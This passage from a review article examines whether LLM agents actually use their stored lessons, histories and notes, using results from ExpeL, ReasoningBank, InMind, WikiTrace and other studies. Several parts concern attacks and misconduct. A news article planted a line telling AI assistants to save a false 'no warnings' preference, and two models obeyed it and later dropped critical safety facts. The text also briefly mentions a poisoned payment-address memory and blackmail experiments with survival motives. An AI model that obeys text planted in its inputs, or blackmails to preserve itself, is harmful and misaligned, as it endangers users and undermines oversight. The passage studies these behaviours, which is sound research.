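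Successful histories also helped in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, where agents collected their own successful attempts and used them as examples. Their success rate rose from 73% to 89% in ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% in the game Wordcraft, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. Selecting the most useful examples and collections raised the ALFWorld figure to 93%.

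The weak effect of lessons also appeared in larger and newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ExpeL scored 53 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After the various edits to its lessons, it scored between 47 and 56. Zhao and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones solved more tasks but were just as insensitive to changes in their lessons. The researchers had expected larger models to benefit more from lessons, because each model in ExpeL writes its own and they expected larger models to write more informative ones.

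### Lessons without histories

Google Research's *ReasoningBank* attributes its memory system's success to lessons. It reports that agents with the system outperformed agents without memory by 8.3% on WebArena and 4.6% on SWE-bench Verified. On the latter, they also took almost three fewer steps per task, which the paper attributes to agents consulting the reasons behind past decisions.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons in WebArena, agents succeeded less often on all four groups of sites, which were shopping, content management, a Reddit-like forum and maps. But corrupting the lessons, swapping in irrelevant ones or replacing them with symbols barely lowered success, and some altered versions worked slightly better than the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models all showed this pattern. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the presence of lessons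 rather than their content.

A deletion test alone would not have shown this. It isn't clear why symbols would help an agent use a website. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the text's mere presence or its style may be responsible. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because each group of sites has only 106 to 187 tasks. At a success rate near 45%, the margin of error for one group is 10 to 13 points, which is larger than the gain Google reported. The agreement across groups and models is better evidence than any single comparison.

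### Lessons that mislead

One of the study's three explanations is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the new task. To test this, the researchers examined WebArena tasks in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. They sorted the failures into three types. In some, the lessons distracted the agent from the user's goal. In others, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the page, such as where to find a button. In the rest, it drew a conclusion before checking it.

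| Sites | Model | Distraction | Wrong assumption | Premature conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2% | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Content management | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Forum | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Maps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Shopping | Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Content management | Qwen3-32B | 75.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
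| Forum | Qwen3-32B | 61.9% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| Maps | Qwen3-32B | 74.1% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Distraction accounted for most of the failures with Qwen3-32B, and the same was true of Qwen3-14B. Gemini's failures were more varied.

In one example, a shopper asked what refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons noted that one of them "advises against clicking into details if the total is visible", and reported the visible total, $2,126.32, without opening the order. The agent without lessons opened an order and reported $365.42, including $15 for shipping. A language model judge failed the first answer and passed the second.

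The judge seems to have wrongly passed the second answer. That agent reported on order 170, which is dated May 17, 2023 in another of the paper's examples. The agent with lessons had at least found an order from 2022. This is only one case, but it casts some doubt on how the researchers separated successes from failures.

Some of the failures may also come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from lessons. In the example of a premature conclusion, the agent is asked for the latest order being processed and gives a cancelled one. No lesson appears in the printed reasoning. A rerun baseline would have shown how many such failures to expect by chance.

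The refund case also complicates the claim that agents disregard lessons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents "frequently ignore or misuse" them, but an agent that misuses a lesson, unlike one that ignores it, acts differently because of it, as the agent with the refund question apparently did.

Useful and harmful lessons can cancel out in an average success rate. Gemini's percentages imply that at least 84 of the 584 tasks succeeded without lessons but failed with them. Since the overall success rate was higher with lessons, more than 84 other tasks must have changed from failure to success, so the outcome changed in more than a quarter of all tasks. Chance may explain many of those changes, but a small difference in the average doesn't show that the lessons had little effect on individual tasks.

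### Measuring the lesson's pull on the output

The second explanation is that the model gives more weight to nearby text, such as its latest actions and their results, than to lessons placed earlier in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues looked for this inside the model using a method based on integrated gradients.

A model turns each token into a list of numbers. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if someone nudged those numbers slightly. If a tiny change to the word "cancelled" would make the model's chosen action much less likely, that word has a large gradient. In its standard form, the integrated gradients method starts from a blank input, moves towards the real text in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way. That takes a lot of memory with long prompts, so the researchers used a cheaper approximation. For each segment $s$ of the prompt, they calculated

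$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{i \in T_s}\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right\|_2$$

where $T_s$ is the set of tokens in the segment, $x_i$ is the list of numbers for token $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of how unlikely the output is according to the model. The double bars turn the gradient for each token into a single size. A high score means that the output is sensitive to small changes in that part of the prompt.

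The researchers divided ExpeL's prompts into instructions, lessons, histories and the current attempt. In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the lessons had low scores in every layer, and corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text changed little. The histories had moderate, steady scores, and the current attempt had the highest scores in the later layers.

These scores fit the results of the edits, but they are weaker evidence about cause. They come only from the prompt just before the agent's final action. A lesson about where to start searching could shape the first few steps and no longer matter by then, and its influence would now appear in the current attempt. Averaging over tokens can also hide one decisive word in a long lesson. When the researchers emptied the lesson slot, its score went up in the early layers, so the score evidently depends on the slot and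 its format as well as on meaning.

### Tasks where neither record helps

The third explanation is that models can do some tasks from what they learned in training, so experience adds little. The researchers tested ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, whose questions each require several facts. With Qwen3-32B, it answered 62 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly with its memory intact, and between 63 and 65 after each of the seven edits. On Musique, it scored 48 with its memory intact and between 43 and 47 after the edits.

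With Qwen3-14B on Musique, by contrast, six of the seven edited versions scored higher than the intact one, which scored 37. The highest score was 44. With 100 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance.

The results suggest that stored experience is of little use for these questions. They don't explain why agents use histories more than lessons, because here the histories made no difference either. It is also unclear whether the models could manage without help, since they got more than half of the Musique questions wrong. Stored experience probably didn't help because the models lacked particular facts, which neither a general lesson about searching nor a history of another question would supply. The edits also changed only one kind of record at a time, so an agent that lost its histories still had the lessons drawn from them, and vice versa.

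### How much the study establishes

The evidence that histories matter in ALFWorld is strong, because the losses are large and recur across models and memory systems. The evidence that lessons have no effect is much weaker. G-Memory completed one fewer task out of 134 when its lessons were replaced with filler, but the margin of error was again about 10 points. The ALFWorld scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 134, which suggests that each came from a single run. A consistent 10-point benefit from lessons would probably have shown up somewhere among so many models and systems, but a benefit of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

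A more basic problem is that Zhao and colleagues define faithful use as a change in the agent's behaviour, but mostly measure the effect of their edits by its success rate, which can stay the same when the agent's actions change. Success rate also doesn't measure safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by a partly overlapping team (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues), found that experience from harmless tasks alone can make agents less safe in high-risk situations.

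The study therefore supports the conclusion that the specific wording of the lessons usually contributed little to average success in these systems, but not the broader claim that agents ignore their lessons. More specific lessons might do better, and the payment-address memory in Pan and colleagues' flight-booking experiment shows that a single stored text can change what an agent does. To compare histories and lessons fairly, researchers would have to put the same fact in both, change it in each, and see which change has more effect on the next relevant action.

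### Letting the agent ask

Lessons might also have little effect because agents receive them at the wrong time. Most systems supply them at the start of a task or at every step, whether or not the agent needs advice. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, let the agent decide when to receive them. Their method, ExpWeaver, adds an instruction to the prompt saying that past experience is available. While reasoning about its next step, the agent can write a marker that requests help. The software then retrieves relevant records and adds them to the context before the agent acts.

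The researchers tried this with ReasoningBank, G-Memory and two systems that store experience as workflows or skills. Across seven models, it did better in nearly all settings than supplying experience at the start or at every step. But some models hardly ever asked for help. This table gives the average number of requests per task with ReasoningBank:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop (online shopping) | HotpotQA |
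|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.17 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The system kept storing lessons in ReasoningBank, but GPT-5.2 never requested one. If GPT-5.2 did better with ExpWeaver than when it received lessons at the start, the reason must have been the absence of lessons, the new instruction or chance.

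Zhao and colleagues interpret the low counts as a sign that stronger models need less help. That fits GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked for help in WebShop far more often than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Some models may tend to use optional features less, regardless of how much help they need.

In ALFWorld, agents asked for lessons mostly at the first step. Later requests often came after they had repeatedly failed to find an object. Requests also tended to coincide with peaks in entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Wang and colleagues used to choose which old reasoning to delete. If agents use lessons mainly at the start and when stuck, a measurement taken just before the final action will often miss the lessons' influence.

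To test whether the retrieved text mattered, the researchers let agents ask for stored experience but returned nothing. Scores fell in all 12 combinations of two models, two memory systems and three sets of tasks, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. In a second test, they supplied real experience at random steps, about as often as the agents had asked for it. Scores were lower than ExpWeaver's in every combination, and in 10 of the 12 they were also lower than when agents asked and received nothing. Experience supplied at random steps seems to have distracted the agents.

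One of these drops can't be entirely due to the missing text. With G-Memory, Qwen3-32B made an average of 0.04 requests per WebShop task, so it made requests in at most 4% of tasks. Even if removing the text had turned a perfect score into zero in all of those tasks, the average would have fallen by at most 4 points. It fell by 6.0, from 45.6 to 39.5. At least 2 points of the drop must therefore have another cause, probably variation between runs, even though the figures are averages of three runs. Some of the smaller drops may have the same cause.

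The agreement across all 12 combinations still suggests that agents benefit from experience they request. It doesn't show that they use the content of that experience, because the researchers didn't give them irrelevant lessons or filler at the same moments for comparison.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do ALFWorld tasks by rewarding it for success. The version trained with ExpWeaver scored 5.3 points higher than one given lessons at the start and 8.0 points higher than one given them at every step. All three scored higher than a version trained without experience.

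### Copying similar records

Histories may influence agents more than lessons do because an agent can copy them. A lesson such as "refine the search query" leaves the agent to work out what to type, whereas a history of a similar task contains a search it can reuse. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such copying, which they call experience-following. The more similar a new task was to the one in a retrieved record, the more similar the agent's output was to the recorded output.

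The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks from network data. Each memory record is a pair $(q_i, e_i)$, where $q_i$ is an earlier task and $e_i$ is what the agent did. For a new task, the software retrieves the one to four records whose $q_i$ is most similar to it.

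The correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy, because two nearly identical questions about a patient should lead to nearly identical code even if the agent never sees the earlier answer. In a more convincing test with AgentDriver, the researchers retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's stored paths with the paths that human drivers took. Performance changed immediately, so the agent was using the content of the records. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions widened over time, because the agent copied its own errors, stored the results and then copied those too.

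The choice of records therefore matters. Xiong and colleagues gave each agent 100 or 180 initial records and tried different rules for adding and deleting records. The figures below are success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Records in memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial records only | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Every attempt added | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
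| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| As above, minus records that led to poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| As above, minus rarely used records too | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Checking attempts against the right answer more than doubled EHRAgent's success rate, but an agent in ordinary use doesn't have an answer key. The researchers used one to stand in for a person who reviews each attempt, so these rows show what a very reliable reviewer could achieve.

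The rule for deleting records that led to poor results looks at what happened after each retrieval. If the software has retrieved a record $f_i$ times, it deletes the record when

$$f_i > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}\Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta$$

Here $\Phi$ scores the agent's work on each later task for which it saw the record, $n$ is the minimum number of uses before the software judges the record, and $\beta$ is the lowest acceptable average. A record that falls below $\beta$ may not have caused the poor results, since it may have come up mainly on hard tasks. The rule also depends heavily on $\Phi$. When a language model did the scoring instead of the answer key, deletion lowered the CIC-IoT agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model misjudged good work and the software then deleted useful records.

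When scoring was reliable, many of the deleted EHRAgent records came from tasks that looked similar to new ones but led to different outputs. In the final version of their paper (ACL 2026), Xiong and colleagues add that even an attempt that seems correct can be a misleading example. This can be detected from how the attempt affects later tasks, but not by checking the attempt when the agent stores it.

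## Where a memory is lost: finding it, delivering it, using it

A memory can fail at four points, and evaluators check each one differently. The table shows these checks for the coding agent that had to remember on Wednesday that the staging database was read-only until Friday.

| Where the memory failed | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | The agent saved no note about staging | Ask the agent about staging directly, or search the store |
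| Stored but not found | The note exists, but the search returned something else | Look for the note in Wednesday's context |
| Delivered but not used | The agent had the note in its context and chose staging anyway | Edit the note and see whether the choice changes |
| Used but misapplied | The agent stopped all testing until Friday, though the local copy was available | Compare the action with what the note supports |

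*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar cascade of four gates: preservation, access, utilization and effect. The chance that a memory helps is a product:

$$P(\text{helps}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{delivered} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{delivered}) \times P(\text{helps} \mid \text{used})$$

If each stage works 80% of the time, memory helps in only 41% of the cases where it could.

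### Following each memory after delivery

*Delivered, Not Used* examines what an agent did with each memory already in its context. The agent, running on GPT-6 Luna, worked through the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified in a fixed order. The researchers tested three memory systems. MemGovern is a fixed library of cards about past software repairs, which the agent can search. Mem0 extracts memories from the agent's earlier conversations and adds those that match a new task to the prompt. TencentDB Agent Memory adds general working principles and indexes of longer notes to every model call. Mem0 ran in two configurations, making four setups in total. Each ran through all the bugs four times, for 8,000 attempts. Another 2,000 attempts had no memory.

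The study evaluates each memory at its point of use, which it defines as

$$c_d(m) = \big(q,\ B_d,\ \epsilon_d(m),\ W_d(m),\ \tau\big)$$

Here $q$ is the task, $\epsilon_d(m)$ is the text of memory $m$ that the agent received in delivery $d$, and $B_d$ is everything else the agent could see at that moment. $\tau$ is the record of the whole attempt. $W_d(m)$ is the credit window, the steps whose actions can be credited to the memory. It opens at the first model call that contains the text and closes when a later copy of the same memory replaces this one, or at the end of the attempt.

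A second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged each memory's relevance, accuracy and novelty, whether the agent acted on it, and whether that action helped. In an example from the judge's instructions, a memory recommends a delay between retries in a function called `fetch()`. The agent sees the memory at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7. The judgment depends on what the agent did at step 4. If it had already planned the delay, the memory gets no credit. If it had only asked whether a delay was needed, the memory's influence is undetermined. If it had only printed the code, the judge records that the agent acted on the memory.

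This table combines the two Mem0 configurations. It counts a memory once for as long as an identical copy stays in view.

| | MemGovern | Mem0 | TencentDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories judged | 21,270 | 93,624 | 57,300 |
| Relevant | 1,247 | 1,142 | 4,118 |
| Relevant ones left unused | 51% | 78% | 75% |
| Acted on | 112 | 281 | 321 |
| Helped | 84 | 194 | 143 |
| Made no difference | 3 | 17 | 44 |
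| Harmed | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Effect unclear | 15 | 66 | 132 |

Most of the loss came from delivering irrelevant memories, but agents also left most of the relevant ones unused. Some of these repeated what the agent already knew, but in each system about half or more contained something new to it. When agents did act on a memory, it helped far more often than it harmed. In just over half of those cases, the agent first acted on the memory at a later step than the one where it was delivered, so a test of only the next action would have missed it.

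The four setups fixed between 72.7% and 73.4% of the bugs, compared with 73.0% without memory. They also cost more, from 9% for MemGovern to 293% for TencentDB. Memory helped in 383 attempts, but 89 of those still failed, and 260 were on bugs the agent fixed in all four runs without memory. In one successful attempt, the agent followed a stored skill about a different bug and spent several steps in the wrong part of the program before it recovered.

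The judgements also explained few of the changes in outcome. In 71 attempts, an agent with memory fixed a bug that all four runs without memory had failed to fix, but the judge found a helpful memory in only six of those attempts. Most of the other changes were probably ordinary variation between runs.

These labels don't measure causal effects. In the version of the example where the agent had only printed the code, it might have added the delay even without the memory. The judge can also miss the influence of general advice, which it credits only when a specific detail of an action points to it. It rated TencentDB's working principles relevant in all 1,996 attempts that received them but found that agents acted on them in nine. A principle such as "check your assumptions" could make an agent slightly more careful throughout an attempt without producing any action that the judge could credit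 to it.

MemGovern's figures may also be inflated. Some of its cards came from earlier attempts to fix the same bugs the benchmark uses, and three such cards account for seven of its 84 helpful cases.

### Facts that don't resemble the question

A search can also miss the relevant memory. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark of 125 tasks built around this problem. In one task, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages have no obvious words or topic in common. The model can identify the ingredients in macarons, but it can't connect them with the allergy until the search adds the allergy to its context.

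The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long series of conversations, with 38 more sessions after it. They asked a direct question about the fact and an indirect one whose answer depended on it. For the indirect question, a judge also checked whether the fact had reached the context. As a control, they put the fact next to the indirect question, so no search was needed.

When GPT-5-mini was given the fact, it answered 84.0% of the indirect questions correctly. Six memory systems, each tested with two search models, answered 76% to 100% of the direct questions correctly. On the indirect questions, they delivered the fact in only 0.8% to 12.0% of cases and answered 3.2% to 14.4% correctly. A plain text search did slightly better, at 16.0%. The systems had stored most of the facts, and the model could usually apply them, so most of the failures happened in the search.

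Even 16.0% overstates how often memory was useful. That search answered 20 questions correctly but delivered the fact for only eight, so at least 12 of the correct answers came without it. An assistant may answer correctly just by being careful, for example by mentioning nuts in a macaron recipe to any user. Running the same questions without memory would show how often that happens.

Searching repeatedly didn't help. One system, A-RAG, could search up to fifteen times and still answered only 4.8% or 7.2% of questions correctly, depending on the search model. For example, to warn a cat owner that lilies are poisonous, a system has to guess that it should search its memory for a cat before it knows the user has one.

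The researchers then replaced the search with a profile of at most 200 lines, which GPT-5-mini had rewritten after every session. With this profile, the model's score on indirect questions rose to 68.8%. It also answered 98.4% of the direct questions, so nearly all the facts must have been in the profile. The remaining 15-point gap from the control therefore probably arose mostly after delivery, perhaps because other notes surrounded the fact or the profile had reworded it.

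InMind doesn't measure how common this failure is. It excluded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact looked too much like the question, and it favoured safety cases with clear answers. GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers, though that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 points.

Agents that control their own memory may not search it at all. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a small study, coding agents almost never chose to consult a well-filled store, but software that inserted the same memories at relevant moments delivered them every time. It delivered all ten planted facts through 138 context resets, while the final summary of the session contained none of them. In MemGovern, by contrast, the prompt suggested a search before editing code, and agents retrieved cards in 73% of attempts.

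### Knowing a fact and using it

In InMind, the model usually applied a fact once it had been delivered. *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that much more was lost after delivery in conversations between users and fictional characters. Its benchmark pairs direct questions about the past with situations in which the past should shape the reply. For example, a user who recently talked about an upcoming interview might say only that they feel low today. The reply doesn't have to recount that history, but it must contain a detail or choice that depends on it, so general sympathy doesn't count.

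The last column gives the difference between the two scores on 176 situations with linked direct questions.

| Memory supplied to the reply model | Direct questions correct | Situations handled | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct memories, selected by the researchers | 96.7% | 50.6% | 41.0 |
| MindMem, the researchers' system | 82.6% | 59.0% | 20.1 |
| A-Mem | 73.4% | 34.8% | 37.0 |
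| SimpleMem | 72.8% | 33.9% | 35.9 |
| Mem0 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 38.1 |

Even when given the correct memories, the model failed in 153 of 310 situations. It did worst when it had to adapt to a user's preferences, failing in 28 of 35 cases.

The gap on its own is a poor way to rank systems, because a system can narrow it by forgetting more. SimpleMem's gap is smaller than the gap with the correct memories, but only because SimpleMem answers fewer direct questions correctly. A fairer comparison uses the 36 situations for which all four memory systems answered every linked question correctly. On those, MindMem led the next best system by 19.4 points, or seven situations.

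MindMem also did better than the correct memories alone. It gives the reply model more than memories, because a small trained model first works out what the user may need and suggests how to respond. The memory agent's reminders in the customer-service experiments had the same advantage.

Jia and colleagues audited 100 of MindMem's 127 failures. In 36, the memory never reached the reply model, while in the other 64 it did, but the reply didn't reflect it. They chose the sample to focus on failures of use, so these shares may not hold for all failures. The scoring is also less certain than for factual questions. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80% of the 60 situational replies they checked.

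The stage where the most memories are lost therefore depends on the task. Once the model sees both a nut allergy and a recipe, it is obvious how the allergy should change the recipe, but it is much less clear how an interview next week should change a reply to someone who feels low.

### Notes that models write but barely act on

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested models that write notes about their users. The software put all the notes into the prompt of the next conversation, so search could not fail. In the first conversation, the user asked for help with an ordinary task, such as organising a garage, and mentioned that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote its notes. In the second conversation, the user asked one of 100 unrelated questions, each with two or three facts that the answer had to include. For example, a user with an attached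 garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, and the answer had to warn them about carbon monoxide.

All five models usually recorded the remark as a lasting trait. GPT-6 Luna's notes included the advice to "use gentle, reassuring language". Cahyono measured how much more often the later answers left out a critical fact with these notes than with a prompt that contained only basic facts about the user. A second comparison used notes from the same first conversation without the remark.

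| Model | Notes that recorded the trait | Increase over basic facts | Increase over the control conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 14 points | 3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 7 points | 8 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 100% | 7 points | 3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 3 points | 4 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 5 points | 4 points |

Only the last column isolates the effect of the remark. The increase is clear for DeepSeek (p = 0.01), borderline for Haiku (p = 0.05), and indistinguishable from chance for the other three. For Gemini, most of the apparent effect came from having an earlier conversation at all. Its answers left out a critical fact 16% of the time with basic facts, 27% after the control conversation, and about 30% after the conversation with the remark. Three irrelevant lines of memory raised Gemini's rate to 28%.

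At least by this measure, the models reliably wrote a note but acted on it little. Two judges counted missing facts and did not assess tone, so a model that followed its own advice to be gentle would get no credit for it. A test with 100 questions could also miss a real effect of three or four points.

Notes could change answers when they contained an instruction. In another version, the user asked for a summary of a news article that included a line telling AI assistants to remember that this user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the false preference every time. Their later answers left out a critical fact in 93% and 84% of cases, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. Gemini's median answer fell to four words, and its whole answer to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning." Haiku never saved the line, and Luna's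 answers didn't change.

The false preference works as a positive control, showing that the model reads this part of the prompt and that the test can detect a large effect. The weak result for the trait therefore has more to do with the note's content than its position. A description of someone as anxious doesn't specify what to leave out the way "no warnings" does.

### Tracing use with attention maps

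Repeating every run with each memory changed would take a lot of computation, so researchers also look for signs of memory use in the original run, including inside the model. As a model produces text, components called attention heads give different weights to earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used these weights to map which parts of a stored history an agent was drawing on.

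They first used labelled examples to find the five heads in each model that gave the most weight to relevant memories. They then divided each stored history into steps, and scored each of those steps just before every new action:

$$C_{\ell,t} = \frac{n_t}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\ \sum_{j \in \bar{s}_\ell} \mathrm{Attention}_h(q_t \to j)$$

$C_{\ell,t}$ is the score of stored step $\ell$ before new step $t$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of chosen heads, $q_t$ is the last token before the agent writes, and $\bar{s}_\ell$ contains the thoughts and actions in the stored step, but not its observations. Multiplying by the prompt length $n_t$ makes scores comparable as the prompt grows.

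The map can help identify the probable cause of a failure. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug, and the heads focused on the stored step about heating. But that step contained misleading wording about opening the microwave, and the agent tried to open it, which was wrong in this game. In other failures, the heads gave little weight to the relevant step, or gave an irrelevant step just as much weight.

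To check the scores, the researchers removed parts of the memory. Performance fell clearly when they removed the highest-scoring fifth of the steps and hardly changed when they removed the lowest-scoring fifth. The scores therefore contain information about which steps matter on average, but the causal evidence comes from the removals, not the attention. A high score for one step doesn't show that it changed the action, because the model can attend strongly to a passage and still do what it would have done anyway. The method also ignores observations and any attention after the model starts writing.

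The method takes little compute once the heads are known, but it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Hong and colleagues tested it on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. They also used the maps to guide another model in rewriting the stored histories, which raised Qwen's success rate in ALFWorld from 70.9% to 81.3%. Rewriting without the maps reached 77.6%, so the maps accounted for five more tasks out of 134. This gain is more convincing because rewriting with the maps did better than rewriting without them in all six combinations of model and environment.

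### Asking the agent, or another model

The easiest method is to ask the agent to list the memories it applied, which adds only a few lines of output and works with any model. But the agent may list a memory that only agrees with what it had already decided, or leave out one that influenced it. In the blackmail experiments, sentences about survival looked like a motive but had almost no effect on the decision.

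Cahyono's study also compared what models wrote about their memories with what they did. When the memory described the user as anxious, 78% of DeepSeek's reasoning traces included a decision to leave something out for the user's sake, compared with 1% without that description, and 18% of its answers left out a critical fact. When the memory also mentioned a preference for short answers, fewer traces included such a decision (61%), but more answers left out a critical fact (33%). The mismatch arises partly because the plans in DeepSeek's traces were usually to omit "numbers" or "details", not the critical fact itself. GLM's traces, which were often only about eleven words long, almost never mentioned leaving anything out, although its rate of missing facts rose from 9% to 29%.

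A judge that reads the transcript, like the one in *Delivered, Not Used*, can check an agent's account against its earlier plans and later actions. This needs no extra runs of the agent, but judging the 8,000 attempts took 77,329 model calls and 31.5 hours. Software made sure that the judge had read the steps needed for each kind of verdict, but couldn't check whether it had understood them. The judge was also given the correct fix for each bug, which wouldn't be available in ordinary use, and the researchers didn't measure how well its verdicts matched people's.

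### Testing one memory at a time

Srivastava's method, Causal Memory Intervention, changes the memories directly. A broad search first proposes candidates. The model then answers the question with no memory, with one candidate, and with an altered version of that candidate. If $s$ is the score of an answer, the method calculates

$$\text{Utility}(m_i) = s_{\text{with}}^{(i)} - s_{\text{no}} \qquad \text{Stability}(m_i) = s_{\text{with}}^{(i)} - s_{\text{pert}}^{(i)}$$

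where "pert" marks the altered version. It keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is not negative, so it rejects a helpful memory only when the altered version does better.

Srivastava tested this on 87 questions about long conversations, using 89 useful memories, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 harmful ones invented for the test. The average utility was +0.307 for useful memories, −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for harmful ones. An irrelevant memory in the same slot had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the content of the useful memories mattered. Stability averaged only +0.027 for useful memories, so most alterations must have been too mild to remove the helpful fact.

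The method's final answers scored 0.846, barely above the 0.839 for ordinary similarity search. Its main advantage was that it selected fewer memories, about one per question instead of three, and none of the 54 harmful ones. Similarity search selected 53 of those. But the method used the benchmark's labels for harmful memories, so the result doesn't show that it could have detected them by itself.

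Calculating utility requires the correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have, so the method suits evaluation better than live use unless another model can estimate the scores. It also needs two answers for each candidate memory and one answer with no memory, so five candidates require eleven test answers before the final one. For a coding agent, each answer could be a run of many steps, and a researcher would have to repeat each run to separate the memory's effect from chance.

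Testing each memory alone can also mislead. Suppose one note says a meeting is on Tuesday and another postpones it by a day. The agent needs both notes, but each may get a utility of zero because neither gives the right answer alone. Testing memories alone does avoid the problem that duplicated facts cause for deletion tests, because each copy shows its full benefit when it is the only memory in the context.

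The cheaper methods can narrow down which memories to test. In *Delivered, Not Used*, two of MemGovern's cards accounted for seven of its ten harmful cases. One of them misled the agent on the same bug in all four runs. That card summarised a proposed fix that the project's developers had later replaced. A researcher could rerun the agent on that bug repeatedly with and without the card, which would take far fewer runs than testing the whole library.

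## When notes steer the agent wrongly

If a note causes an agent to fail a task, the agent has used that note, so both harm and help are evidence of use. The two can cancel out in an average success rate, so *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately.

### Gain and Regression

Their agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first attempted each task three times without memory. Let $B_i$ be the majority result for task $i$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $M_{i,t}$ be the result of attempt $t$ with memory. Then

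$$\text{Gain} = \Pr_{i,t}(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0) \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr_{i,t}(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

Gain is how often the agent with memory succeeds at tasks it usually fails without it. Regression is how often it fails at tasks it usually solves without memory. Suppose an agent usually solves 80 of 100 tasks. With memory, it solves 10 of the other 20 but fails 5 of the 80. Gain is 50% and Regression is about 6%, while the average success rate shows only a rise from 80% to 85%.

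The researchers used eight sets of tasks, covering household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and everyday apps. Their memory system, WikiTrace, extracts up to three lessons from each past attempt. It links each lesson to a summary of why that attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full log. The agent sees all the lessons at the start and can open the linked summaries and logs. For comparison, another agent received the same lessons without the links.

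| Memory | Average score | Gain above a rerun | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – | 9.7% |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 27 points | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their sources | 90.2 | 35 points | 4.5% |

The researchers got the 9.7% baseline by running the agent three more times without memory and measuring the share of attempts it failed at tasks it had usually solved. Lessons alone gave a Regression of 6.5%, which is below that baseline, so the 6.5% can't be read as the share of tasks that lessons ruined. Lessons could still have done harm, because they might have prevented most of the chance failures and caused some new ones, and the rate doesn't distinguish these effects.

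### Tracing failures to a note

To find failures that notes caused, Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases from five memory systems in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for the first turn where the two diverged. It traced 184 failures, or 52%, to a memory item the agent had followed. In 70 of these the item was wrong, in 41 the agent applied a sound item outside its scope, in 45 it misused a sound item, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171.

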